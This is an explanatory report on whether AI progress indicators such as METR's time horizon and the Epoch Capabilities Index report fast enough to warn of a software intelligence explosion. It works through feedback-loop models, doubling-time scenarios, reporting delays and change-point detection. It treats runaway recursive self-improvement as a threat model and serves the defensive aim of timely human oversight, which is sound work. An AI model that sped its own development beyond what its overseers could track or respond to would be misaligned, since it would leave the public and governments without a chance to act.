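# Can AI progress indicators report fast enough to give early warning?

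## What an early warning has to catch, and how fast it could arrive

Indicators of AI progress are repeated measurements used to judge how fast artificial intelligence is advancing. They include test scores, estimates of the longest task an AI system can finish by itself, and company figures on how much work staff hand over to AI systems. Governments, AI developers and outside researchers watch them for signs of danger. One possible danger is that progress will speed up because AI systems now do a growing part of the research that produces better AI systems. If it does, the people who would have to respond need to find out while a response can still make a difference. The warning window is the time between the start of such an acceleration and the point after which a warning is no use.

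Every indicator describes the past, because someone has to collect and analyse data before publishing a figure, and the figure then ages until the next one replaces it. Suppose a quantity doubles every four months and an institute publishes its value each January, with no delay. By December the true value is almost seven times the published one, and the next figure will be eight times the last. A reader who knows the pace can correct for this as long as the pace holds. Now suppose the quantity instead doubles every month from the start of July. It grows almost threefold in the first half of the year and 64-fold in the second, so the next January figure is about 180 times the previous one. The reader learns of the change only after six doublings at the new pace. Even then, the new figure gives only the year's average pace, about one doubling every seven weeks, and doesn't show when the change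 happened.

The International AI Safety Report, an evidence survey backed by 30 countries, ran into a mild form of this problem. Its first edition came out in January 2025, and an update followed that same year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moves too fast for a single yearly report. They cited, among other examples, a study which found that the length of software tasks the best systems complete half the time had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. At that rate, the length doubles in less than four and a half months.

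### A change of pace

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of developing further AI systems, such as writing code or running experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the feedback loop this could start. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Other technologies have similar loops (better chips run better tools for designing chips), but people still do most of the work in them, which limits how much each cycle can add. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top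 researchers.

An "intelligence explosion" is the case in which this loop compresses years of advances into months or less. It would not require new chip factories, because better software can be used in further research almost at once, whereas new hardware takes years to make and install. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that fast software progress would soon make measures based on computing power a poor guide to the leading developers' AI capabilities.

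Dean Ball, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, thinks the self-improvement loop is unlikely to start with a recognisable event, and expects nearly all of the automation to happen behind closed doors. A threshold score is a poor substitute for such an event because it measures the level of capability, not how fast it is growing. Two developers may have equally capable systems today while one doubles that capability every seven months and the other every month. A year later, the slower developer has roughly tripled it, and the faster one has multiplied it by about four thousand. A high score that arrives at the usual pace, however, leaves everyone about as much time as they had planned on.

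Some dangers depend on the level of AI ability. A system that can help an amateur make a weapon is dangerous at any pace of progress, and a test of that ability is the right way to watch for it. But for the feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement (RSI), an early warning has to catch a rise in the rate of progress. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, defines one of its safety thresholds this way. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says the company reaches the threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was already progressing at about twice its earlier rate.

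### The measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Strong models eventually score close to full marks, and then the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them and somebody has to build a harder one. METR's time horizon instead measures the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first reading for that model as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent.

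The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Algorithmic efficiency describes how much less computing power developers need over time to reach a given level of performance.

A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. A quantity that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*D* in *t* months. Two quantities can have quite different doubling times over the same period of progress, so a doubling time means little unless the reader knows which quantity it describes.

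Economists also sort indicators by when they move relative to the event people want to foresee. A leading indicator moves before it, as building permits do before houses go up, and a lagging indicator moves after it. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises several leading indicators for AI that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has proposed. One is the share of changes to a company's code that AI systems both write and review, with little human involvement. Another is how much higher-level decision-making companies leave to AI systems in practice. Benchmark scores tend to lag, because companies usually announce them when they release a model to the public and may already have a stronger one by then. Even a leading indicator gives the public early warning only if it is published in time. A company might count its AI-reviewed code every week but publish the count a year later,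 after the event it could have warned about.

### Speeds that researchers have measured

METR's time horizon has the longest record. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time of the 50 percent horizon at around 200 days, or seven months, since 2019, but at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days, or about three months, for models since 2024. Later estimates are a little slower. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave 4.2 months for METR's 80 percent horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported a doubling roughly every four months. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for horizons above about 16 hours, which the strongest models of 2026 reached. The difference between three months and four is therefore hard to settle, and it would be rash to read it as a slowdown.

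The ECI rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025, according to Epoch, and by 14 points a year in its September 2026 update. These figures can't be converted into a doubling time because the scale's zero point and unit are conventions, as on a Celsius thermometer. A model with 160 points is therefore not twice as capable as one with 80. Steady progress appears as a straight line on the index, and an acceleration as a steeper line.

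ECI points can still be roughly converted into doublings of METR's time horizon. The logarithm of the horizon also rises in close to a straight line, so each doubling corresponds to a similar number of ECI points. At three doublings and 15 points a year, that is about five points per doubling. This conversion also roughly fits the earlier period. Epoch found that the index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, which puts the earlier rate near eight points a year. At five points per doubling, the horizon would have doubled every seven and a half months, close to METR's figure for the longer period. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two measures cover different tasks, but it is good enough for comparing speeds.

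The speed-up of 2024 looks like the effect of a new training method. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of progress from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of faster progress on three, including the ECI and the time horizon. Two separate straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other curves fitted nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact rate remains uncertain. The fit does not require AI systems to have sped up their own development. A change of pace can have an ordinary cause, so whoever detects one still has to find out why it happened.

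### Speeds that models of the feedback loop imply

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually give dates, but testing a measurement schedule requires a forecast of how long each further doubling would take.

In a simple framework from Forethought, Eth and Davidson hold the amount of hardware fixed, assume AI systems can do all the work of AI research, and weigh two forces. Better software gives the developer more and better automated researchers, but each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more research. From past data, they conclude that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had to grow. If so, the gains from automated research outweigh the diminishing returns, and each doubling of software efficiency arrives sooner than the last. They start from a doubling about every six months.

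Chan and colleagues put numbers on the sequence. They write *A* for the quality of software and *E* for effective research labour, and let software improve at the rate

$dA/dt = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$.

Here λ measures how much more progress comes from more labour, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. When research is fully automated, labour *E* grows in proportion to software quality *A*, so *E* equals a constant times *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A* to the power λ − β. As software improves, this rate rises if the ratio *r* = λ/β is greater than one and falls if *r* is less than one.

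Estimates from three areas of AI research average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before it. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of how long training efficiency currently takes to double through software alone. The next five take about 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the seventh takes less than one. After a year the fourth doubling is almost complete, and five more fit into the following five months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the beginning. If the first doubling took six months, Forethought's figure, and later ones shortened at the same rate, the first doubling of less than a month would begin after about 21 months instead of 15.

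This model measures time from full automation, which no developer has reached, and leaves out limits on computing power and data. Taken literally, it also implies that *A* becomes infinite after about 19 months, because the doubling times have a finite sum. Chan and colleagues say that such models break down in this limit.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity at a fixed date. For example, if a quantity *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the doubling times shrink so slowly that their sum has no upper limit. A more important factor is what Ord calls the generation time, the time from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. Growth can head for infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly toward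 zero. In practice it cannot shrink forever, and Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can cut it no further.

Today's generation time is long compared with the later doublings in the sequence above, since a large training run can take three months or more. If that stays so, progress could still average one doubling a month, but it would come in jumps, with nothing new for three months and then a system three doublings ahead. An index that plots one point per model would show little gradual rise before each jump. Developers can also shorten the generation time by repeatedly training the same model further, which would produce intermediate versions that could fill in the index if someone measured them.

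Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's finding about Anthropic to estimate how much research labour must have increased. (She took no part in METR's investigation and did not see the unredacted report.) In her model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", improvements in algorithms and architecture that get more from the same compute. If software alone doubles the pace of overall progress, the multipliers must be growing more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three. Finding new multipliers takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown by the square of the speed-up, a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also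 uses up easy ideas sooner, so the labour increase must be larger still. Cotra settles on a factor of roughly ten, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends heavily on the compounding. Her square rule, which makes today's uplift look so large, also implies that doubling the growth of compute multipliers again would take four times the effective labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The next systems may well provide that much, given how far the uplift has apparently come already.

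The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in the same month, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Its forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that can take over AI research, in 2027. They put the chance of a system that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had previously put his median for the AI researcher around 2030. The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and METR's report was the largest influence on them. They can't be reduced to a single doubling time, but under them both milestones could fall within one calendar year, between two editions of a yearly publication. Mowshowitz, who shares much of the group's worry, puts the chance that the AI researcher arrives in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

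Some estimates imply even faster progress. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, suggesting that automation could speed up progress by a factor of two to 20. That would shorten a four-month doubling time to between two months and six days. The same article reports Davidson's suggestion of a thousand-fold leap in capabilities within a year, which is ten doublings, or one about every five weeks.

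### Reasons to expect slower progress

Computing power for experiments may be the tightest limit. New ideas have to be tested, and a million automated researchers would share the same stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu, cited by Chan and colleagues, find that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow. Better algorithms alone do not remove this obstacle. They reduce the computing an experiment needs, but they make training more productive in the same proportion, so new ideas have to be tested at a larger scale. It is unknown whether experiments have to grow like this. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small training runs, though such tests may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

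The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. The three central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these ranges include values below 1, at which the loop would fade. The data come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the added computing power, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which biases them downward. Finally, a few tasks that are hard to automate could hold up everything else, and nobody has good data on which tasks these would be.

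The technology writer Ramez Naam has made the fullest recent case for doubt. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published that November, adds evidence from OpenAI's own research. Naam reports that the length of task the company's systems complete there at 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

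This is the best objection to any estimate of speed based on benchmarks, because it draws on the activity that would have to accelerate. But its evidence covers only a few months and comes mainly from one company. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because Anthropic has published less detail. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks at Anthropic, so both it and Naam's objection could be true. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how far the finding extends beyond such tasks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complained that the report leaves out too much, and Cotra agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better evidence.

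Larger panels of forecasters expect even slower progress. According to Mogensen and Stockton, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and practised forecasters for detailed predictions. In its survey of April and May 2026, published as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median panellist saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI must outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

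These dates are hard to reconcile with the measured speeds. Going from a 16-hour task to one of about 2,000 hours, a working year, takes seven doublings. Even at one doubling every twelve months, AI would get there by about 2033. So the panel must expect either a much slower trend than any METR has measured, or a long gap between finishing year-long test tasks and doing whole jobs well. Naam's evidence gives some support for such a gap. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and the survey took place before METR's report on Anthropic.

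### Five reference doubling times

Nobody knows which of these speeds is right, and people close to the subject have misjudged even the near future. Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had given only about a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that followed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI risk researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. So it would be unwise to design a measurement schedule for only the most likely speed. Five doubling times cover the range well enough.

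| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in a year | From 16-hour to 2,000-hour tasks | Rough equivalent in ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 7 years | 5 |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 years | 9 |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 2 years 4 months | 15 |
| 3 months | 2 times | 16 times | 1 year 9 months | 20 |
| 1 month | 8 times | about 4,100 times | 7 months | 60 |

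The last column uses the conversion of five points per doubling, which at 60 points a year extrapolates far beyond the evidence for it.

A **twelve-month doubling time** would be slower than METR's average since 2019. The gains from reasoning models would have to run out with no comparable method to replace them, and growth in computing power would probably have to slow too. Automated researchers would mostly wait for chips or work on ideas with diminishing returns.

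**Seven months** would be a return to the longer trend, and requires that the steeper line since 2024 was a temporary effect of one new training method. AI systems could still do much of the research, but their help would have to do little more than offset the growing difficulty of the work.

**Four months** would continue the pace measured in 2026 without any new event, with new methods, more computing power and help from AI together sustaining it. This is the natural baseline for an alarm, since an acceleration would have to stand out against it.

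A **three-month doubling time** could have two explanations. METR's 89-day trend may have been right all along, in which case nothing has changed. Or the feedback loop may have started. In the sequence Chan and colleagues describe, the doubling time falls past three months within the first year after full automation. An observer couldn't tell which explanation is right from the three-month figure alone, but could tell from whether the next doubling is shorter again.

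A doubling time of **one month** requires the loop to compound. Research would have to be almost completely automated, *r* would have to stay well above one through half a dozen doublings, and experiments would have to make do with the available chips. Developers would also need either a generation time much shorter than today's training runs or jumps of several doublings from one system to the next. Meeting all these conditions would be difficult. Still, progress that runs nearly twice as fast would shorten a doubling time of three or four months to around two, and Anthropic is already there if METR's estimate for the company carries over to time horizons.

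## How to calculate how out of date an indicator is

How far out of date a figure is depends on its doubling time, which shows how quickly it goes out of date, and its age, which anyone can work out from the publisher's dates.

### Four dates

Four dates matter for any published figure: the end of data collection, the end of the analysis, publication, and the next publication. The reporting delay *L* runs from the end of data collection to publication, and the update interval *C* runs from one publication to the next. The formulas don't use the end of the analysis, but a publisher who wants to be faster needs that date to tell whether the analysis or the review and layout takes too long.

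The IMF, in its standard for national economic data, calls how often data are compiled "periodicity" and the time between the reference date and release "timeliness". Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, distinguishes timeliness from "punctuality", which is how closely a publisher sticks to its announced release date. For example, a report on conditions in December that comes out every June, as announced, is punctual but six months out of date.

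Delays can also change over time. Quast (2025), in *Behind Schedule?*, built a monthly index from public records of how well countries observe the IMF's data standards and found a notable decline in timely releases since 2017. Estimating *L* from a publisher's last few releases is therefore safer than relying on its stated schedule.

A figure is already *L* old when it is published. It ages until the next figure replaces it at age *L* + *C*, and the age of the latest figure then drops back to *L*. Because this age rises at a constant rate between releases, its average is *L* + *C*/2.

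Engineers who design networks for sensors and vehicles use the same construction, and Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, give formulas that also cover irregular schedules. The greatest age a figure reaches is the gap between its data cut-off and the next one, plus the delay of the *next* figure. If a yearly report normally takes six months to appear but the next edition takes nine, the old figure will be 21 months old before anyone can replace it. Uneven gaps raise the average age as well. For a fixed delay, the average is

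$L + \overline{C^2}/(2\overline{C})$,

where the bars stand for averages over many intervals. Suppose the delay is six months and the gaps alternate between three months and 21. The average gap is still a year, but the average age is 15.4 months instead of 12, because most days fall in the long gaps.

A figure that averages over a period needs a correction, because it describes a date before the period ended. For example, if a survey reports the average over a calendar year of a quantity that doubles every four months, that average equals the quantity's value at about the end of July. The figure is therefore already about five months out of date when the year ends.

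### Growth that the latest figure leaves out

With a doubling time of *D*, the growth that a reader of the latest figure cannot see is a factor of

$2^{\text{age}/D}$.

How inaccurate an old reading becomes depends on what is being measured. Yates and colleagues distinguish stable systems, in which the error of an old reading levels off, from unstable ones, in which it grows exponentially. The temperature of a room with a working thermostat is stable, so even last week's reading is a decent guess. A quantity that keeps doubling behaves like an unstable system.

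Suppose an institute stops collecting data on 31 December 2026, publishes at the end of June 2027, and publishes again at the end of June 2028. Then *L* is six months, *C* is 12 months, and the figure's age runs from six months to 18. If the indicator doubles every four months, the figure is already 1.5 doublings behind when it is published, a factor of 2.8. Just before the next edition, it is 4.5 doublings behind, a factor of about 23. If the figure was a time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, it would still be the latest one available in June 2028, when the true value would be around 360 hours, or nine working weeks.

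The hidden factor averages about 9.5 over the twelve months between editions. This is more than the factor of 8 calculated from the average age of twelve months, because so much of the growth falls near the end of that period. If the institute had reported an average for 2026 instead of the December value, the extra five months of age would raise the worst-case factor from 23 to 54.

The table gives the worst case for four schedules and the five reference doubling times. It assumes the reporting delay is half the update interval, so the greatest ages are 18, 9, 4.5 and 1.5 months.

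| Doubling time | Yearly | Half-yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 7 months | 5.9 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 23 times | 4.8 times | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 64 times | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 262,000 times | 512 times | 23 times | 2.8 times |

How out of date an indicator is depends only on the ratio of its age to the doubling time of what it measures. A monthly indicator of something that doubles every month is as stale as a yearly indicator of something that doubles every year. As a rule of thumb, hidden growth stays below a factor of two as long as *L* + *C* is shorter than the doubling time. A quarterly indicator meets this condition if the doubling time is seven months, but narrowly fails if it is four.

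ECI points can't be turned into ratios, so the correction for an old reading is added to it. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, a reading that is 18 months old is about 22 points behind.

The formula also assumes smooth growth. If progress comes in eightfold jumps every three months, the doubling time still averages one month, so the formula gives a hidden factor of 2.8 for a six-week-old figure. But the figure would be either up to date or wrong by a factor of eight, depending on whether a new system had arrived in the meantime.

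### When a warning is still in time

An indicator is fast enough to warn if

$L + C + \text{detection delay} + \text{response time} < W$,

where *W* is the warning window. *L* and *C* both appear because of the worst case, in which progress accelerates just after data collection has closed. The change then has to wait a full interval for the next cut-off and a full delay for publication. The first figure after the change may not stand out from noise, so the detection delay allows for further readings. In this sum it starts at the first figure that covers the new pace, so as not to count the same wait twice.

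The response time is how long governments or companies need to act once they are convinced. This calculation takes it as given, but it could easily be the largest term. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and they want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. The next table assumes a response time of three months, which makes sense only for measures prepared in advance. It also assumes that one further reading is enough to confirm the change, which is probably optimistic.

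| Indicator | *L* | *C* | Detection delay | Response time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | 3 months | 33 months |
| Half-yearly | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 18 months |
| Quarterly | 1.5 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 10.5 months |
| Monthly | 0.5 months | 1 month | 1 month | 3 months | 5.5 months |

If the warning window is twelve months, the yearly and half-yearly indicators are too slow. The yearly one would be too slow even if a single reading were conclusive and everyone responded immediately. The quarterly indicator is fast enough, but if it needed two further readings instead of one, its total would be 13.5 months, which is too long.

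For slow indicators, most of the lag comes from the update interval, which adds to the wait for the next cut-off and again for every further reading. In the yearly case, it accounts for 24 of the 33 months. Cutting the delay from six months to one would help much less than publishing twice a year. For a monthly indicator, more than half of the total is response time. Publishing it weekly with the same delay would save a month and a half, as would halving the response time.

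A frequent indicator can still have a long delay. If a company publishes monthly figures only after half a year, the total is eleven months. *L* accounts for more than half of that, and a more frequent schedule would hardly help.

Publishing more often can make an indicator more out of date. Yates and colleagues describe this effect in networks, where a source that sends updates as fast as it can creates a backlog, so the receiver gets outdated information. The same could happen to a small team of analysts. Suppose they need two months to analyze each data set, work on one at a time, and collect a new one every month. The sixth data set will be ready seven months after it is collected, and the delay will keep growing. If they collected data every second month, the delay would stay at two months.

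### When each doubling is shorter than the last

So far the doubling time has been constant. In a compounding feedback loop it shrinks. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, the total is

$D + rD + r^2D + \dots = \frac{D}{1-r}$.

(This *r* is not the *r* that Chan and colleagues use for the returns to research.) Multiplying the series by *r* gives the same series without its first term, *D*, so the total minus *r* times the total equals *D*. If the first doubling takes four months, all the doublings together take 20 months when *r* is 0.8 and eight months when *r* is 0.5.

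*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells an example with *r* = 0.5 that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked through in 1985. If AI did the work of doubling computer speeds, each doubling would make the AI workers twice as fast and halve the time to the next one. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third half a year, and so on, and all of them would fit into four years.

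Infinitely many doublings can't actually happen, but this matters less for a measurement schedule than it might seem, because the early doublings take up nearly all of the time. At *r* = 0.8, the first ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take almost 18 of the 20 months. At *r* = 0.5, the first five take all but a week of the eight months.

The next table shows how many readings come out before the time is up. It uses the same delays as before and again assumes that the acceleration starts just after a data cut-off.

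| Indicator | First reading after the start | Readings in 20 months (*r* = 0.8) | Readings in 8 months (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | after 18 months | 1 | 0 |
| Half-yearly | after 9 months | 2 | 0 |
| Quarterly | after 4.5 months | 6 | 2 |
| Monthly | after 1.5 months | 19 | 7 |

These counts make the slower schedules look better than they are, because the early readings show little of the acceleration. At *r* = 0.8, the quantity has doubled about 1.6 times after six months. At a steady four-month pace it would have doubled 1.5 times, and no real indicator is precise enough to separate the two. After twelve months it has doubled 4.1 times instead of three, so it has grown 17-fold instead of eightfold, which might be enough of a difference to raise an alarm.

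Every schedule in the table has a data cut-off at month twelve, so at that point they differ only in reporting delay. The yearly figure with the 17-fold growth comes out in month 18, when the quantity has doubled ten times and each further doubling takes less than two weeks. The half-yearly figure comes out in month 15, the quarterly one halfway through month 14, and the monthly one about four weeks before that. None of them leaves much time, and at *r* = 0.5 there is even less. The second quarterly reading, which would be the first to show anything unusual, comes out two weeks before the end of the eight months.

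Even a series of good measurements can't prove that doubling times will keep getting shorter. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. They can still show that progress has sped up, and that should be enough for a warning.

### Sampling at twice the highest frequency

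In signal processing, reconstructing a signal such as a sound wave from separate samples requires sampling it at more than twice its highest frequency. This rule does not justify a similar one for indicators, such as two readings per doubling.

The analogy helps with fluctuations around a trend. Sampling too slowly loses detail and can also create false patterns, as when wagon wheels in old films seem to turn backwards. Suppose AI companies released their strongest models in a ten-month cycle, and an institute took a reading every twelve months. Each reading would fall two months later in the cycle than the one before, and the published series would show a wave that repeated every five years. An analyst might well mistake the rising half of that wave for an acceleration.

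The rule doesn't work for the trend itself, because a doubling is not a cycle and a quantity that only goes up has no highest frequency from which to set a sampling rate. If growth is steady and the measurements are exact, two readings taken years apart are enough to determine the whole curve. If the pace changes suddenly, the curve contains arbitrarily high frequencies, so no sampling rate is high enough.

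The rule also assumes that the signal is reconstructed afterwards, using samples from before and after each moment, whereas someone who needs a warning has only past samples, which are noisy. It also doesn't account for reporting delay, so daily readings published a year late would satisfy it but be useless as a warning.

Extensions of the rule allow measurements to be unevenly spaced as long as their average rate is high enough. But early warning depends on the longest gap between measurements, because progress may accelerate during that gap.

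### What an old figure is still good for

As long as the pace holds, a reader can bring an old figure up to date by multiplying it by the hidden growth. An error in the doubling time makes the correction wrong, and the older the figure, the larger the effect. The measurements of METR's time horizon do not settle whether the doubling time is three months or four. That difference changes the corrected value by 9 percent for a figure that is six weeks old and by a factor of 2.8 for one that is 18 months old.

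An old figure also gives a minimum for what AI can do now, because the best available systems rarely get worse. If a test showed last year that one of them could do something dangerous, that is still true today. A reading above a danger threshold therefore remains a reason to act however old it is, while a reading below the threshold quickly becomes less useful.

If the trend has changed, however, the reader extrapolates with a doubling time that no longer applies. For example, if six months ago the doubling time fell from four months to one, the quantity behind the 18-month-old figure doubled three times in the first twelve months and six times since, growing by a factor of 512. A reader who corrects for the figure's age at the old pace estimates a factor of 23, which is too low by another factor of 23. Ignoring the figure's age entirely would have produced the same error if the pace had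 never changed.

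## How many readings it takes to tell an acceleration from noise

The schedules above allowed for one more reading to confirm a change of pace. One is often not enough, and in those cases even an institute that publishes every figure the day it is measured will warn late.

Suppose a new model scores five points above the trend line on the ECI. The score may be a fluke, since benchmarks have a limited number of questions and some models happen to suit them. The developer may have made a one-off jump, for instance by training a much larger model than usual, with progress then continuing at the old pace. Or progress may have sped up. One score can't distinguish these explanations, but later models' scores can. After a fluke they fall back to the line, after a jump they stay about five points above it, and on a faster trend they keep moving further away. Those scores are noisy too, so it usually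 takes several more models to tell which explanation is right.

### Page's cumulative-sum test

Statisticians call this problem change-point detection, and much of the theory comes from quality control in factories. An inspector who measures parts from a machine wants to know quickly when the machine goes out of adjustment, but doesn't want to stop production for every odd part. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the earliest methods, the Shewhart chart, which compares each new reading with a fixed limit. The chart ignores earlier readings, so ten in a row that are slightly high but within the limit don't trigger an alarm.

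In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead. His cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, gives each reading $X_n$ a score $\ell(X_n)$, the logarithm of how much more probable that reading is after the change than before it. The running total is

$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)), \quad W_0 = 0$,

and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold *b*. If the readings scatter normally around 0 before the change and around μ after it, with standard deviation σ, the score is

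$\ell(x) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\left(x - \frac{\mu}{2}\right)$.

A reading therefore adds to the total if it is closer to the new level than to the old one. Before the change, the average score is negative, so the total keeps returning to zero; after the change, it climbs. Without the reset to zero, a long period without a change would produce a large negative total that later readings would first have to cancel out.

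Xie and colleagues give an example in which σ is 1 and the average moves from 0 to 0.1 after 500 readings, a change too small to see on a chart. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 readings after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at reading 112.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how good this trade can get. According to the survey *Beyond boundaries* (2024), he measured false alarms by the average number of readings until one occurs when nothing has changed, and delay by its average in the worst case. He proved that when false alarms are very rare, no test with the same false-alarm rate is faster than CUSUM, to a first approximation. Moustakides proved in 1986 that the test is exactly optimal if the distributions before and after the change are known,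 as *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) recounts. The delay, in readings, is roughly

$|\log \alpha| / D$,

where α is the false-alarm rate per reading and *D* is the average score of a reading after the change. Rarer false alarms are cheap: going from one in 100 readings to one in 1,000 lengthens the delay by only half. Small changes are expensive. With normal noise *D* equals μ²/2σ², so a change half as large takes four times as long to detect.

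### The delay for a change of slope

An AI indicator rises all the time, so an acceleration appears as a change in its slope. The derivation and figures below are original to this report.

Assume that the old slope and the date of the break are known exactly. Extend the old line past the break and record how far each new reading lies above it. If the slope has risen by δ, a reading taken at time *t* after the break lies δ*t* above the line on average, give or take the noise σ. The least-squares estimate of δ then has a standard error (its typical error) of

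$\sigma / \sqrt{\textstyle\sum t_i^2}$.

With readings Δ apart over a total time *T*, the sum of the squared times is about *T*³/3Δ. An analyst who wants the estimate to lie *z* standard errors above zero therefore has to wait

$T \approx \left(\frac{3z^2\sigma^2\Delta}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$.

Suppose the ECI accelerates from 15 to 30 points a year, σ is 2 points, a new reading arrives every seven weeks, and *z* is 2. Then *T* is about 3.7 months. Weekly readings would cut *T* to about 1.9 months.

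The noise of 2 points is an assumption. The 90 percent intervals Epoch AI gives for leading reasoning models of late 2024 and early 2025 imply a measurement error of roughly 1 to 1.5 points, and models also scatter around the trend for other reasons. Seven weeks between records is slightly optimistic, since the scores listed in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include eleven new records between April 2024 and November 2025, or one about every eight weeks.

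The delay in detecting an acceleration varies with the cube root of the time between readings, so taking seven times as many readings only about halves it. Halving the time between readings shortens the delay by 21 percent, while halving the noise shortens it by 37 percent. An institute with a limited budget may therefore do better to reduce noise by using a larger set of tasks than to test more often.

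*T* is measured from when the pace changes, so it replaces both the update interval and the detection delay in the earlier sum for judging whether a warning is in time. A monthly indicator with the same noise would need about 3.1 months, or three readings, rather than the two allowed in the earlier table.

The formula also gives only a typical delay. After 3.7 months the estimate reaches two standard errors on average, so about half the time it will still be below that threshold. A 90 percent chance of detection requires about 5.1 months.

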